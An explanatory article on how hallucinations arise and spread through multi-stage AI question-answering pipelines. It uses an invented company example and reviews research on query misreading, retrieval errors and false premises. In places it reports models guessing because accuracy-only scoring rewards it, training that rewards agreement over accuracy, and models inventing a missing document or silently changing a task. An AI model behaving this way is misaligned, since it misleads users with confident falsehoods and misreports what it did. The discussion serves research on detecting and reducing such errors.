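# Hallucination in Multi-Stage AI Question Answering: How Errors Enter, Spread and Affect Trust

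## How an answering pipeline works and what counts as hallucination in it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It nearly always answers factual questions fluently, but some of its answers are false and read just like the true ones. Researchers and journalists call these false answers hallucinations.

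The first popular chatbots answered from the model alone. Many systems now work out what the user wants, search the web or a private archive, draw a conclusion from the results, and write an answer, often with citations. Such a system is a pipeline, meaning that it produces an answer in several stages, each using the output of earlier ones. Searching gives the model a firmer basis than its training, but a language model still carries out much of the process and can make mistakes at each stage. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the research, conclude that hallucinations can arise at any stage and then build up over later steps. Chrysos, Li and colleagues, in *Agentic AI in the Wild*, the outline of a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, expect the problem to grow when models make sequences of decisions without continuous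 human oversight.

### The four stages

The stages are query understanding, evidence gathering, reasoning and response synthesis. An invented example shows what passes between them. Norvik is a made-up company, and a user asks: "By what percentage did Norvik's full-time workforce in Germany grow from 2023 to 2024?" Suppose that the company has published these figures for its staff in Germany, which are also invented:

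| Year | Full-time staff | All staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 750 | not given |
| 2023 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 900 | 1,200 |

Query understanding turns the user's sentence into a task. The sentence specifies a company, a country, one group of employees, two years, 2023 as the base of the comparison, and a percentage as the form of the answer. The stage passes on a restatement of these details, usually with some search queries. Depending on the design, later stages may work from the restatement instead of the user's own words.

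Evidence gathering runs the queries and passes the retrieved passages to the next stage. In a correct run, it finds 800 for 2023 and 900 for 2024, and it keeps each figure labeled with "full-time," "Germany," the year and the page where it appears. Without these labels, the figures would be of little use to the next stage.

The reasoning stage works out what the evidence implies. Here it calculates (900 − 800) / 800 = 0.125 and passes on the conclusion that full-time staff grew by 12.5%. Reasoning counts as a separate stage, even when the step is this small, because it can fail when retrieval is perfect. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, describes false inferences and wrong calculations in such cases.

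Response synthesis writes the answer: "Norvik's full-time workforce in Germany grew by 12.5%, from 800 people in 2023 to 900 in 2024", with a citation to the staff table. That sentence contains three claims, a claim being the smallest statement that a reader can check by itself. The 800 and the 900 are in the table. The 12.5% is not on any page, but it follows from the other two figures by arithmetic, so it is still grounded, meaning that the evidence the system retrieved supports it. A checker that only searched the source for the string "12.5%" would wrongly reject a correct answer.

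The trajectory of such a run is its full record, including the plans, searches, retrieved texts, intermediate conclusions and final answer. The user normally sees only the final answer.

### From a single search to a research report

The simplest common pipeline uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and gives them to a model as the basis for its answer. In the fixed form of RAG, the designer sets the order of steps in advance. The system searches a collection once and places the best-matching passages in the model's input, and the model writes the answer. Query understanding is often minimal, since the user's sentence may serve directly as the search query. The model can use the Norvik table if the search retrieves it, but if not, the system doesn't search again. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that search and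 write, describes standard RAG as having a fixed workflow, a single step of reasoning and no way of correcting its own actions.

A search agent is a language model that chooses its own next actions, such as searches and page visits, in a loop instead of following a fixed order. After a poor first search, it can reword the query, open another page or split the question up, and it stops when it has enough information to answer. The search agents that Shi and colleagues describe still produce a concise answer with explicit citations.

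Lin and colleagues write the loop out formally, and the formulas make plain how one round depends on another. At step *t* the agent has a goal *g* and a belief state *b<sub>t</sub>*, which is its current internal account of the situation. It makes its next plan from these alone:

*p<sub>t</sub>* = Φ(*b<sub>t</sub>*, *g*)

where Φ stands for the model's planning. The plan leads to an action, say a search. The action brings back an observation, the observation goes into memory, and the agent updates its belief state for the next round. The true state of the world appears nowhere in the planning formula. It reaches the agent only through observations, and the belief state is an input to those as well. A false entry in the belief state can therefore affect both what the agent looks for and what it extracts from a page once it gets there.

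A deep research system is an agent that plans, searches many sources and writes a cited report. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models this work as loops of planning, searching and summarizing, with the report as the last summary. The system's job is longer than a search agent's, and it also has to combine web pages, tables and charts and handle conflicts between them sensibly.

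The system also has to divide the question, and Shi and colleagues describe three ways to do this. In parallel planning, the model writes all the sub-questions at once. This suits the Norvik question, because the 2023 and 2024 lookups are independent. In sequential planning, each sub-question depends on earlier results. If the user had asked about growth in the country where most of Norvik's staff work, the system would have to find that country first. Tree-based planning explores several branches, drops the unpromising ones and backtracks where necessary. Parallel planning is quick, but the plan is typically made in one shot, so the search results can't be used to correct it.

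Long tasks also use memory management, which stores, updates and prunes intermediate findings. Shi and colleagues list it alongside query planning, information acquisition and answer generation, and do not list reasoning separately. Memory is not one of the four stages above because it serves all of them. However, shortening a finding in memory can remove a label such as "full-time", even without a new search or calculation.

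The names for these systems are not yet settled. Shi and colleagues count the search agent as a first phase of "deep research" and put systems that propose hypotheses and run experiments in a third phase. The narrower use of "deep research" is more convenient for judging answers, because a paragraph with two citations and a report with sixty need different amounts of checking.

### What counts as a hallucination

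A common research definition of hallucination is "content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) quote it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and remark that the word now covers a vast array of failures. Lin and colleagues report a division into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word to mean plausible falsehoods, whatever the source.

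A pipeline needs a broad definition of hallucination, which here means content that a model presents as fact or as the user's request but that is false or unsupported by its sources or instructions. The definition covers the user's request because a model can invent what the user wanted during query understanding, before it has stated anything about the world.

Truth and support are different tests, and an answer can pass one and fail the other. A pipeline might be asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a question used by Farquhar and colleagues. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the KRAS protein.

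The pipeline might retrieve a page that misprints the target as G12D, and repeat the misprint. The answer is false but grounded. Zhan and colleagues would not attribute this error to the model, because they treat the search engine as an external source and concentrate on errors that the model introduces. The wide definition counts it as a hallucination because the reader is misinformed wherever the error came from. Checking a second source might have prevented the error, but better writing would not have.

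Or the retrieved pages might not mention the target at all, and the model might supply "G12C" from its training. The answer would then be true but ungrounded, and an accuracy test would mark it correct. Calling a correct answer a hallucination may not be reasonable in a quiz, but it is in a system that offers its citations as the reason to believe its answers, because the reader cannot tell this answer from an equally fluent wrong one. Zhan and colleagues call a claim a fabrication when nothing in the retrieved evidence supports it, whether or not it is true. They use misattribution for a claim whose cited source does not support it, even if another retrieved source does.

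If the pipeline retrieves the same unhelpful pages and answers "G12D", the answer is false and ungrounded. Most people mean this kind of error when they say "hallucination", and nearly every definition covers it.

The remaining case passes both tests. The user asks for the drug's target, and the pipeline reports, correctly and with a sound citation, which cancer the drug is used to treat. The answer is grounded but addresses the wrong question. In a less obvious example from Zhan and colleagues, a user asks for help finding a full-time job, and the system's plan omits "full-time". Every vacancy it then lists can be real, and every link can work. They call this an intent hallucination, and they distinguish plans that neglect a restriction from actions that misread or drift away from the request. Finding either fault requires checking the answer against the question, because comparing it with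 its sources will not reveal the problem.

Not every failure is a hallucination. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of hallucination in agents, distinguishes wrong actions, which include any incorrect or suboptimal action, from hallucinated actions, which result from fabricated or misperceived information. An agent that visits ten pages when two would have been enough has wasted money, but it hasn't made anything up. Arithmetic errors are closer to hallucination, and under the wide definition they count as hallucinations once the model presents the wrong number as a fact.

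### Confabulation, and the objection to "hallucination"

Some writers prefer the word confabulation, which comes from medicine. There it means producing false or distorted memories without intending to deceive. It occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, in Alzheimer's disease and after certain brain injuries. A patient may say that an event from weeks ago happened yesterday, or describe an event that never happened, and is typically confident and unaware that anything is wrong. The word appeals to people who study language models because a model can also fill a gap with something plausible that looks no different from the rest of its answer.

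In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues narrow the term "confabulation" to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that sets the model's chance choices of words. For example, given identical instructions, a model sometimes names G12C as sotorasib's target and sometimes G12D. Kalai and colleagues give an example that also fits this definition. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

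Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude from the narrow sense errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think it unhelpful to put such different mechanisms under one name. The narrow sense is also practical, because arbitrary answers can be detected by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning, which is the idea behind the "semantic entropy" in their title. A model that gives the same false answer ten times out of ten does not confabulate in this sense, and their method will not catch the error. Other work on uncertainty has adopted this usage, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which describes confabulation as incompatible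 answers to the same factual query.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" to cover almost all hallucination. The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines the term as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". It also includes output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context, and it treats "hallucination" as the colloquial name. A false answer that a model gives ten times out of ten is therefore a confabulation for NIST but not for Farquhar and colleagues. A buyer who reads that a product has a low "confabulation rate" should find out which sense the seller means, because a system that is consistently wrong could do very well on the narrower measure.

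The main objection to the word "hallucination" is that it misdescribes what happens. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, while a language model that produces a false birthday has generated a likely-looking string without misperceiving anything. Kalai and colleagues concede that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from the human experience, and NIST records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human characteristics to software. The computer scientist Mary Shaw also objects that the word makes plain errors look like quirks of the system. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the metaphor needs care but keep the word, arguing that its wide adoption reflects an important phenomenon.

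The objection seems correct, but it also applies to "confabulation", which is the name of a symptom in people with damaged memories. An older technical use of "hallucination" fits better. Computer vision researchers spoke of "hallucinating" a face when they deliberately had a program add plausible detail to a blurred picture. For text, the word now means something close to detail that the input does not contain. Used this way, it describes how a text relates to the facts, the sources or the request, which anyone can check without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

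### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both the training of models and the tests that developers use to compare them. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some of that text follows patterns, as spelling does, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from any rule. The researchers prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. The bound has correction terms that are small when there are many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A model will therefore make errors where it can't learn to tell valid statements from invalid ones, even if its training text contains no mistakes. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts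 that occur exactly once in the training data, so if 20% of birthdays occur once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while declining to answer scores zero. Developers who tune and select models by such scores therefore end up with models that guess.

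The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence for the part about tests. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet its accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers also had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and decline to answer when the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four; for Google's Gemini 3 Pro it went from 71% to 61%. When the researchers took off a point for each wrong answer, declining in these cases raised all four scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The results clearly show that scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing. They are weaker evidence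 about how much of any given model's guessing comes from the scoring, since the researchers did not retrain any models.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable people find these models, gives two other accounts of the cause. The first is that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their judgments can reward agreement over accuracy. The second is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain summary of Kalai's work, argues instead that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These two positions are closer than they look, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, which includes "I don't know" whenever an answer exists. A model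 can therefore avoid giving wrong answers if it is allowed to decline questions, though it will sometimes be wrong if it must answer them all.

Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models that search. Retrieval helps a great deal when it finds a fact the model lacks, such as a person's birthday. When the search finds nothing, the model still lacks the fact, and its training still favors guessing. In a pipeline, this can happen well before the stage that writes the answer. If the evidence stage must return a number and isn't allowed to report "not found", it encourages guessing in the same way as an exam that gives no credit for blank answers.

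## Checking how the question was understood

A pipeline can make an error before it searches for anything. In the Norvik example, the user asks by what percentage the company's full-time workforce in Germany grew from 2023 to 2024. Suppose the query understanding stage restates this as "growth of Norvik's workforce in Germany, 2023 to 2024", leaving out "full-time". The evidence stage correctly finds workforce figures of 1,000 for 2023 and 1,200 for 2024. The reasoning stage calculates (1,200 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.2. The answer reads "Norvik's workforce in Germany grew by 20%", with a link to the company's staff table.

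The right answer was 12.5%. Every later stage worked correctly, and a reader who followed the link would find both numbers there, so the mistake shows only when someone compares the answer with the question.

### From one question to several searches

A system that splits a question into sub-questions writes one or more search queries for each. It also has to plan the sub-questions either all at once or one at a time. In *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026), a model decides whether the question is a comparison. If it is, the model plans all the sub-questions at once, because the question already names the things to compare. For any other question, it plans them one at a time.

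The decomposition errors that Lin and colleagues describe include putting sub-questions in the wrong order, omitting necessary ones and adding redundant ones. Omission seems to do more harm than redundancy. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compared the number of sub-questions in a system's plans with the number of steps that each test question required. Plans that were one sub-question short had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 0.408, compared with 0.479 for plans with the exact number and 0.686 for plans with one extra. The three groups of plans were for different questions, so some of the gap may come from the questions' difficulty. Extra sub-questions can also do harm. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that splitting an already specific question can add noise and distract from its intent.

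Decomposition isn't always a major source of errors. It caused only 8% of them in *PRISM* (2025), which tested a system on multi-step questions. The share may be higher in real use, because users, unlike people who write test questions, often don't take care to give their questions one clear meaning.

Systems also reword queries to make them easier to match with documents, but this can make retrieval worse. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found that automatic rewriting of 648 finance questions made retrieval worse for 34.7% of them and better for 18.8%. Nearly all the rewrites replaced words, including the helpful ones. Whether a rewrite helped seemed to depend on whether the new words were closer to the vocabulary of the documents or further from it. For example, one user asked a personal finance question about how "taking over payments" works. The rewrite added "in e-commerce platforms",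 an invented premise that would send the search to the wrong subject.

A rewrite can also change a question's meaning in less obvious ways. In an example from *Fishing for Answers* (2025), a user who had left a company three years earlier asked whether they could still recover their contributions to a housing fund. The system searched for time limits on withdrawals after resignation and retrieved passages about the standard withdrawal process. It missed the rules on recovering money from a former employer.

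Rewording a question can change what a system does, even when the meaning stays the same. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, studied systems that decide for themselves whether to search. Such rewording reversed one model's decision in up to 55% of cases. On a set of multi-step questions, spelling mistakes cut one system's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6%. An older experiment on GPT-3.5 separates the effect of wording from random variation between answers. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, collected six answers to each question. All six were right for 56.4% of questions when the wording stayed the same, and for 44.3% when it varied. The most common of the six answers was right about equally often either way, so the rewordings mainly made the answers less consistent.

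### Misunderstanding or hallucination?

A misreading can be classed as a hallucination if the user's words, or the context they supplied, made the intended meaning clear. This is a useful test. The Norvik question contained "full-time", so a restatement without it misreports the request and is a hallucination under the wide definition. If the user had asked only about "the workforce" while thinking of full-time staff, a system that counted everyone would have made an ordinary misunderstanding, as a human researcher could easily have done. It would become a hallucination if the system then stated that the user had asked for part-time staff to be included.

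*WeFair* (2026), a paper on short-video search, makes a slightly different distinction. It counts unsupported additions to a query as hallucination and uses "intent drift" for changes that the user's history supports but that miss the current need. For example, a user searches for "crepe cake" after watching many videos of people eating, and also watched recipe tutorials longer ago. Adding "how to make" to the query has some basis in that history, but it turns a search for entertainment into a search for instructions.

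Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, introduced the term intent hallucination and gave it a formal definition. They represent a query *q* as a set of requirements, *C*(*q*). A model hallucinates intent when it responds as if the query contained some other set, *Ĉ*(*q*). In one of their examples, a user wants three Spanish explorers who sailed around the world, and GPT-4o includes Magellan, who was born in Portugal. (Magellan also died before the voyage was over, so the example is worse than it looks.)

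Their test has 20,068 queries. Of these, 5,000 test for omissions. Within this group, 3,000 ask for facts and 2,000 for stories or poems, and half of each type have more than four requirements. The other 15,068 ask the model to work with several pieces of text, such as three articles to compare, but the researchers removed one piece from each query. A good response points out the missing text. To score an answer, a model lists the query's requirements, checks each one and gives a mark out of 10, with more weight on the important requirements. On 1,000 answers, these marks were closer to human marks than a model's overall ratings were, with a mean squared error of 0.50 against 4.72.

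Hao and colleagues ran samples from each category on seven non-reasoning models from before 2025. Between 20% and 57% of the answers to factual queries met every requirement. When a piece of text was missing, only 4% to 29% of the responses were fully faithful. Some models made up the missing article and continued with the task. Others changed the task without noting it, for example from judging how well a response answered a query to judging how well it summarized an article.

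The paper concludes that performance falls as requirements are added, but its figures are mixed. On culture questions, Llama 3 70B did better with more than four requirements (66%) than with fewer (48%). The models also did better on details such as time, place and qualifiers than on the main subject or action, so losing "full-time" may not be the most typical error. The rates are out of date, but scoring each requirement separately is still useful.

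### Good citations for a broader question

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) deleted details from research questions, ran three deep research agents on the full and shortened versions, and had a model score every answer against the needs expressed in the full question. In one test, they deleted only restrictions on scope, such as time, place or population. On one set of questions, this cut the average score of DR Tulu, an agent trained for research, from 0.791 to 0.615, and that of GPT-5.4 with search tools from 0.610 to 0.466. The effect was smaller on the other two sets, and on one of them neither agent's drop was statistically significant.

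Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, did not change significantly. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for bleeding after tonsil removal. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Wen and colleagues conclude that underspecified questions do not cause more hallucination. That is fair for their experiment, since the agents never saw the missing restriction and couldn't have ignored it. But the conclusion doesn't apply when an agent drops a restriction that the user did specify, even though the later stages then work from the same shortened question and can produce the same well-cited answer.

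### False premises and questions with no answer

Sometimes the mistake is in the question. A user might ask why Norvik's full-time workforce in Germany shrank in 2024, although it grew from 800 to 900. If the plan begins with "find the reasons for the cuts", the search may well turn up a closed office or a hiring freeze, and the answer will explain a decline that never happened. The first step of the plan should be to check whether the workforce shrank.

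*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) distinguishes false premises from two other problems. One is a question that breaks a formal rule, such as a request for percentage growth from a starting figure of zero. The other is a question whose answer the available evidence doesn't determine. For instance, Norvik's published figures don't include total staff for 2022, so nobody can use them to calculate how the whole workforce grew from 2022 to 2023. A system should correct a false premise, explain why a calculation is impossible, and say when evidence is missing.

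Models may fail to point out that a question is impossible even when they have the information internally. Du and Hu measured the activity inside 11 models before they began to answer math and code questions. A simple measure of this activity separated answerable questions from impossible ones with an average score of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models still sometimes gave ordinary answers to impossible questions, such as 0 for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Strengthening the internal signal made some models more likely to point out the problem. The main results cover only math and code, and Du and Hu warn against treating false premises as the same kind of failure.

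Models differ widely in how often they accept false premises. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' devices invented answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions. The rates for three comparable small models were about 43 to 62 percentage points lower. According to *MultiHoax* (2025), recent models easily handle obvious false premises, so researchers now need subtler ones to test them.

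Searching can also help reveal false premises. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, found that agents often detected false descriptions in a question more easily than ambiguity, probably because the search results contradicted them. However, *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak premise checking makes general question answering worse.

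### Comparing the plan with the question

Checking the user's question against the plan takes four steps:

1. List every restriction in the question, using the user's words, and note anything that the question takes for granted. Do this before looking at the plan.
2. Match each restriction to the search, filter or calculation that applies it. Then look through the plan for anything the user did not ask for, and check that no sub-question depends on a result that comes later.
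3. Have a model restate the question from the plan alone, and compare the result with the original. A model that can see the original may simply copy the missing word back in.
4. Repair any difference and compare again. If the user's words leave the point open, consider asking.

For the faulty Norvik plan, the second step gives this result:

| Restriction | Where the plan applies it |
|---|---|
| Norvik | Both searches |
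| Germany | Both searches |
| Full-time staff | Nowhere |
| 2023 and 2024 | One search for each year |
| Growth from the 2023 figure | Calculation |
| Percentage | Calculation and final answer |

Even with "full-time" added to the searches, a search engine may return a page with both sets of figures, so the system should also filter what it extracts from the page.

*Hi-Q* (2026) automates part of this procedure. After the system splits a question in two, a model checks whether the two parts together are equivalent to the original and contain all its restrictions. If they aren't, the model writes a corrected pair.

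An experiment on scientific writing suggests why the list should come first. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) slightly altered the meaning of texts on 80 topics, for example by changing how often something happens. Four judge models approved the altered meaning 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding text had also been rewritten. Giving them a short checklist of what had to stay the same reduced these false approvals by 24 to 76 points. Search plans are not scientific prose, but they present a similar difficulty because a restated question may share few words with the original and one missing restriction is easy to overlook.

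The procedure can't resolve ambiguity. If a user asks about "the workforce" without saying who that includes, the plan and the restatement can both match the question perfectly and still miss what the user meant.

### Whether to ask the user

Models rarely ask about ambiguous questions unless a designer prompts or trains them to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, most of them now old, on 1,000 questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60% to 80% of the time. When the models had to answer the same questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time, and they asked less when given documents. The models also labeled many clear questions as ambiguous, so a pipeline that asked the user whenever a model labeled a question ambiguous would ask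 many needless questions.

The agents in Wen and colleagues' study behaved similarly, asking for clarification in at most 1.7% of the runs with the scope removed. Some stated an assumption and carried on, but in three of the four conditions those runs lost more quality than runs in which the agent noticed nothing. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the questions were harder to interpret, so this doesn't show that stating them lowers quality.

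Asking the user what they meant can help an agent get past many more ambiguous steps. Tao and colleagues built 211 multi-step search tasks with 463 ambiguous points. On average, agents that searched and then asked the user got past 93.4% of the ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that kept searching and then guessed. More searching can show that there are several possible answers, but can't reveal which one the user had in mind. The users were simulated and had prepared clues that settled each ambiguity, so real conversations would probably go less smoothly. Reminding the agents to look out for ambiguity helped them notice it, but raised the share of correct final answers only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

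The benefit also has to justify the interruption. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose that a system should ask only when

*V*<sub>ask</sub> > *V*<sub>act</sub>

where *V*<sub>ask</sub> is the expected value of the result after a question, minus the cost of asking and answering it, and *V*<sub>act</sub> is the expected value of acting now. Suppose that someone asks how much Norvik's workforce in Germany grew, and the system thinks there is a 70% chance that they mean all staff and a 30% chance that they mean full-time staff. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, answering "20%" immediately has an expected value of 0.7. Asking first is worth 1 minus the cost of the question, so it makes sense if that cost is below 0.3. In this case there is an even cheaper option, which is to give both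 figures and label them.

In a simulated household-planning task, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples to work from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also asked fewer questions when users could correct an answer afterwards, because a correction takes effort only when the first answer is wrong. Relying on corrections works only if the user can recognize a wrong answer. Someone who doesn't know Norvik's figures has no reason to object to 20%, unless the answer includes a note that it counts all staff.

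A rule for assistants in *SpecEval* (2025) similarly recommends attempting most requests, stating assumptions that the user can correct, and taking more care when a mistake would be hard to undo. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks with missing information, flags questioning as excessive when an agent repeats questions, asks about information already in the task, or asks three or more questions that bring too little improvement for their number.

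Clarifying questions can also lead people to check answers less carefully, an effect that tests with simulated users can easily miss. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. These people spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They also accepted 52% of the answers that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39%.

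They accepted 60% of the answers with an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. In one scenario, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install a smart lock personally, respect that choice, and then recommend a lock that would arrive a week too late. A system that asks questions should therefore recheck its plan against every restriction after the user replies, including those it did not ask about.

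## Checking the evidence that was gathered

Suppose the plan for the Norvik question correctly asks for full-time staff in Germany in 2023 and 2024. For 2024, the system finds 900. For 2023, it finds 750 in a staff report that Norvik published in March 2023. That figure is for 2022, but the system records it as the 2023 figure. The reasoning stage calculates (900 − 750) / 750 = 0.2, and the answer reports growth of 20%.

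Leaving out "full-time" also produced 20%, so two runs of a pipeline could agree on the same wrong number for unrelated reasons. Comparing the answer with the question won't reveal this error, because the answer covers the right company, country, group and years. To catch it, someone has to open the March 2023 report and check the date above the table.

Evidence can be faulty in four ways. The necessary fact may be missing, the text may be irrelevant or out of date, the source may be false, or the system may write as if it had received text that never arrived. These problems need different remedies. For example, another search may find a missing fact, but it may also find more sources that repeat a false claim.

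### From documents to passages

Before a RAG system can search a collection, it splits the documents into short passages called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the query in the same way and retrieves the closest chunks. Many systems then use a second model, a reranker, which compares each retrieved chunk with the query and reorders them. Only the top few go to the model that writes the answer.

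In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of this kind and sorted its wrong answers into 16 types, grouped by the step that caused them. Their examples show how much can go wrong before the model starts writing an answer.

Splitting documents into chunks can separate a fact from the words that identify its subject. In one case, a system was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer, about the Pacific Ocean, referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so the system gave it a low relevance score and didn't retrieve it. Chunks can also be too large. In another case, the model received so much loosely related text about a company's risk management that it answered a question the documents didn't cover.

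The Norvik error could begin the same way. If "31 December 2022" appears above the table in the report and the system splits the text just below that line, the retrieved chunk will contain "Germany", "full-time" and 750, but no date. The only date still attached to the chunk may be the report's 2023 publication date.

Retrieval can fail when a question covers two things. When asked about the financing of two companies, the system retrieved chunks about only one. Retrieval can also return the wrong part of the right document. When a user asked for the year of a corporate governance report, the system retrieved chunks from the report that discussed events in several years, and its answer gave two of those years.

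A reranker can then discard evidence that the search found. One question asked which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The system retrieved the chunk that gave the first defendant's sentence as eight years, but the reranker placed it below the cutoff, and the system named the second defendant, who was sentenced to four.

### How often each step fails

Leung and colleagues ran their pipeline on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and a model marked 832 of the answers as wrong. Their program then worked backwards to find the step responsible for each error. It attributed the error to the writing of the answer if enough of the relevant chunks had reached the answering model, and to the reranker if the reranker had dropped them. It divided the remaining cases between splitting and retrieval by checking whether the right chunks contained the key concepts of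 the question. A model then classified each error ten times, and the most frequent label became the error's type.

The researchers also made two changes to the pipeline and repeated the test. They split the documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length, and they retrieved more chunks and passed more of them on.

| Step | Errors at first | Most common type at first | Errors after the changes |
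|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 239 | Text cut off from its context (207) | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | Relevant chunks missed (229) | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | Relevant chunks ranked too low (53) | 28 |
| Writing the answer | 272 | Retrieved content misread (178) | 288 |
| Total | 832 | | 534 |

In the first test, 560 of the 832 errors, or about two thirds, arose before the model began to write. The two simple changes removed more than half of these early errors. Writing errors rose slightly, perhaps because some questions that had failed at an earlier step now reached the last one.

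The counts are rough. When the researchers examined 377 of the errors, they agreed with the program about the responsible step only 57.8% of the time, and about the exact type 40.3% of the time. But they attributed only 93 of these errors to the writing step, compared with the program's 122, so the finding that most errors begin earlier seems to hold for this pipeline. It may not hold for others. On a second set of questions, the program found no splitting errors, because the set's creators had already divided the text into self-contained passages.

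Leung and colleagues classed only 34 of the 832 errors as fabricated content, which they equate with the usual meaning of "hallucination", and they suggest that retrieval and splitting may deserve more attention. The advice is sound, but the small number depends on a narrow definition. Many of the other errors also ended with the system stating something false as fact. Their classification deliberately excludes faults in the documents themselves, so it can't measure how often a pipeline correctly retrieves false information.

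### Opening and summarizing pages

Unlike Leung and colleagues' pipeline, which uses a fixed collection, web search agents also choose which pages to open from a list of titles and short extracts, and they often summarize a page before passing it on.

An agent that relies on the extract never sees the rest of the page, including any footnote that changes what a number means. Even an agent that opens the page may get only the beginning of a long document. Converting a table to plain text can also detach a figure from its column heading.

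Summaries can mislead even when they are true. Suppose a Norvik page reads "900 full-time employees in Germany, compared with 800 in 2023 and 750 in 2022", and a model shortens this to "900 full-time employees in Germany, up from 750". A later step that calculates growth from 2023 to 2024 will probably use 750 as the starting figure and again get 20%.

The purpose of a summary can also distort it. A model told to find the 2023 figure may label the only figure it finds as the 2023 figure, even if it is from another year. Having the model copy the number with its sentence or table row, the date and the group it covers, and keep a link to the full text, is safer. A checker can then go back to the original page instead of comparing one summary with another.

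Passing everything on can also cause problems. The *RAG Failure Mode Checklist* from LlamaIndex, which makes software for RAG systems, warns that too many chunks can exceed the model's input limit or bury the useful ones, especially those at the beginning or in the middle. So adding more chunks, which helped in Leung and colleagues' test, would at some point start to do harm. Agents can also neglect evidence they have already retrieved, which the DeepHalluBench test measures.

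### Missing evidence

Suppose the system has found correctly dated figures of 750 for 2022 and 900 for 2024, but nothing for 2023. A model could assume steady growth and fill in 825, a plausible number that no source contains. This would give an increase of about 9.1% from 2023 to 2024.

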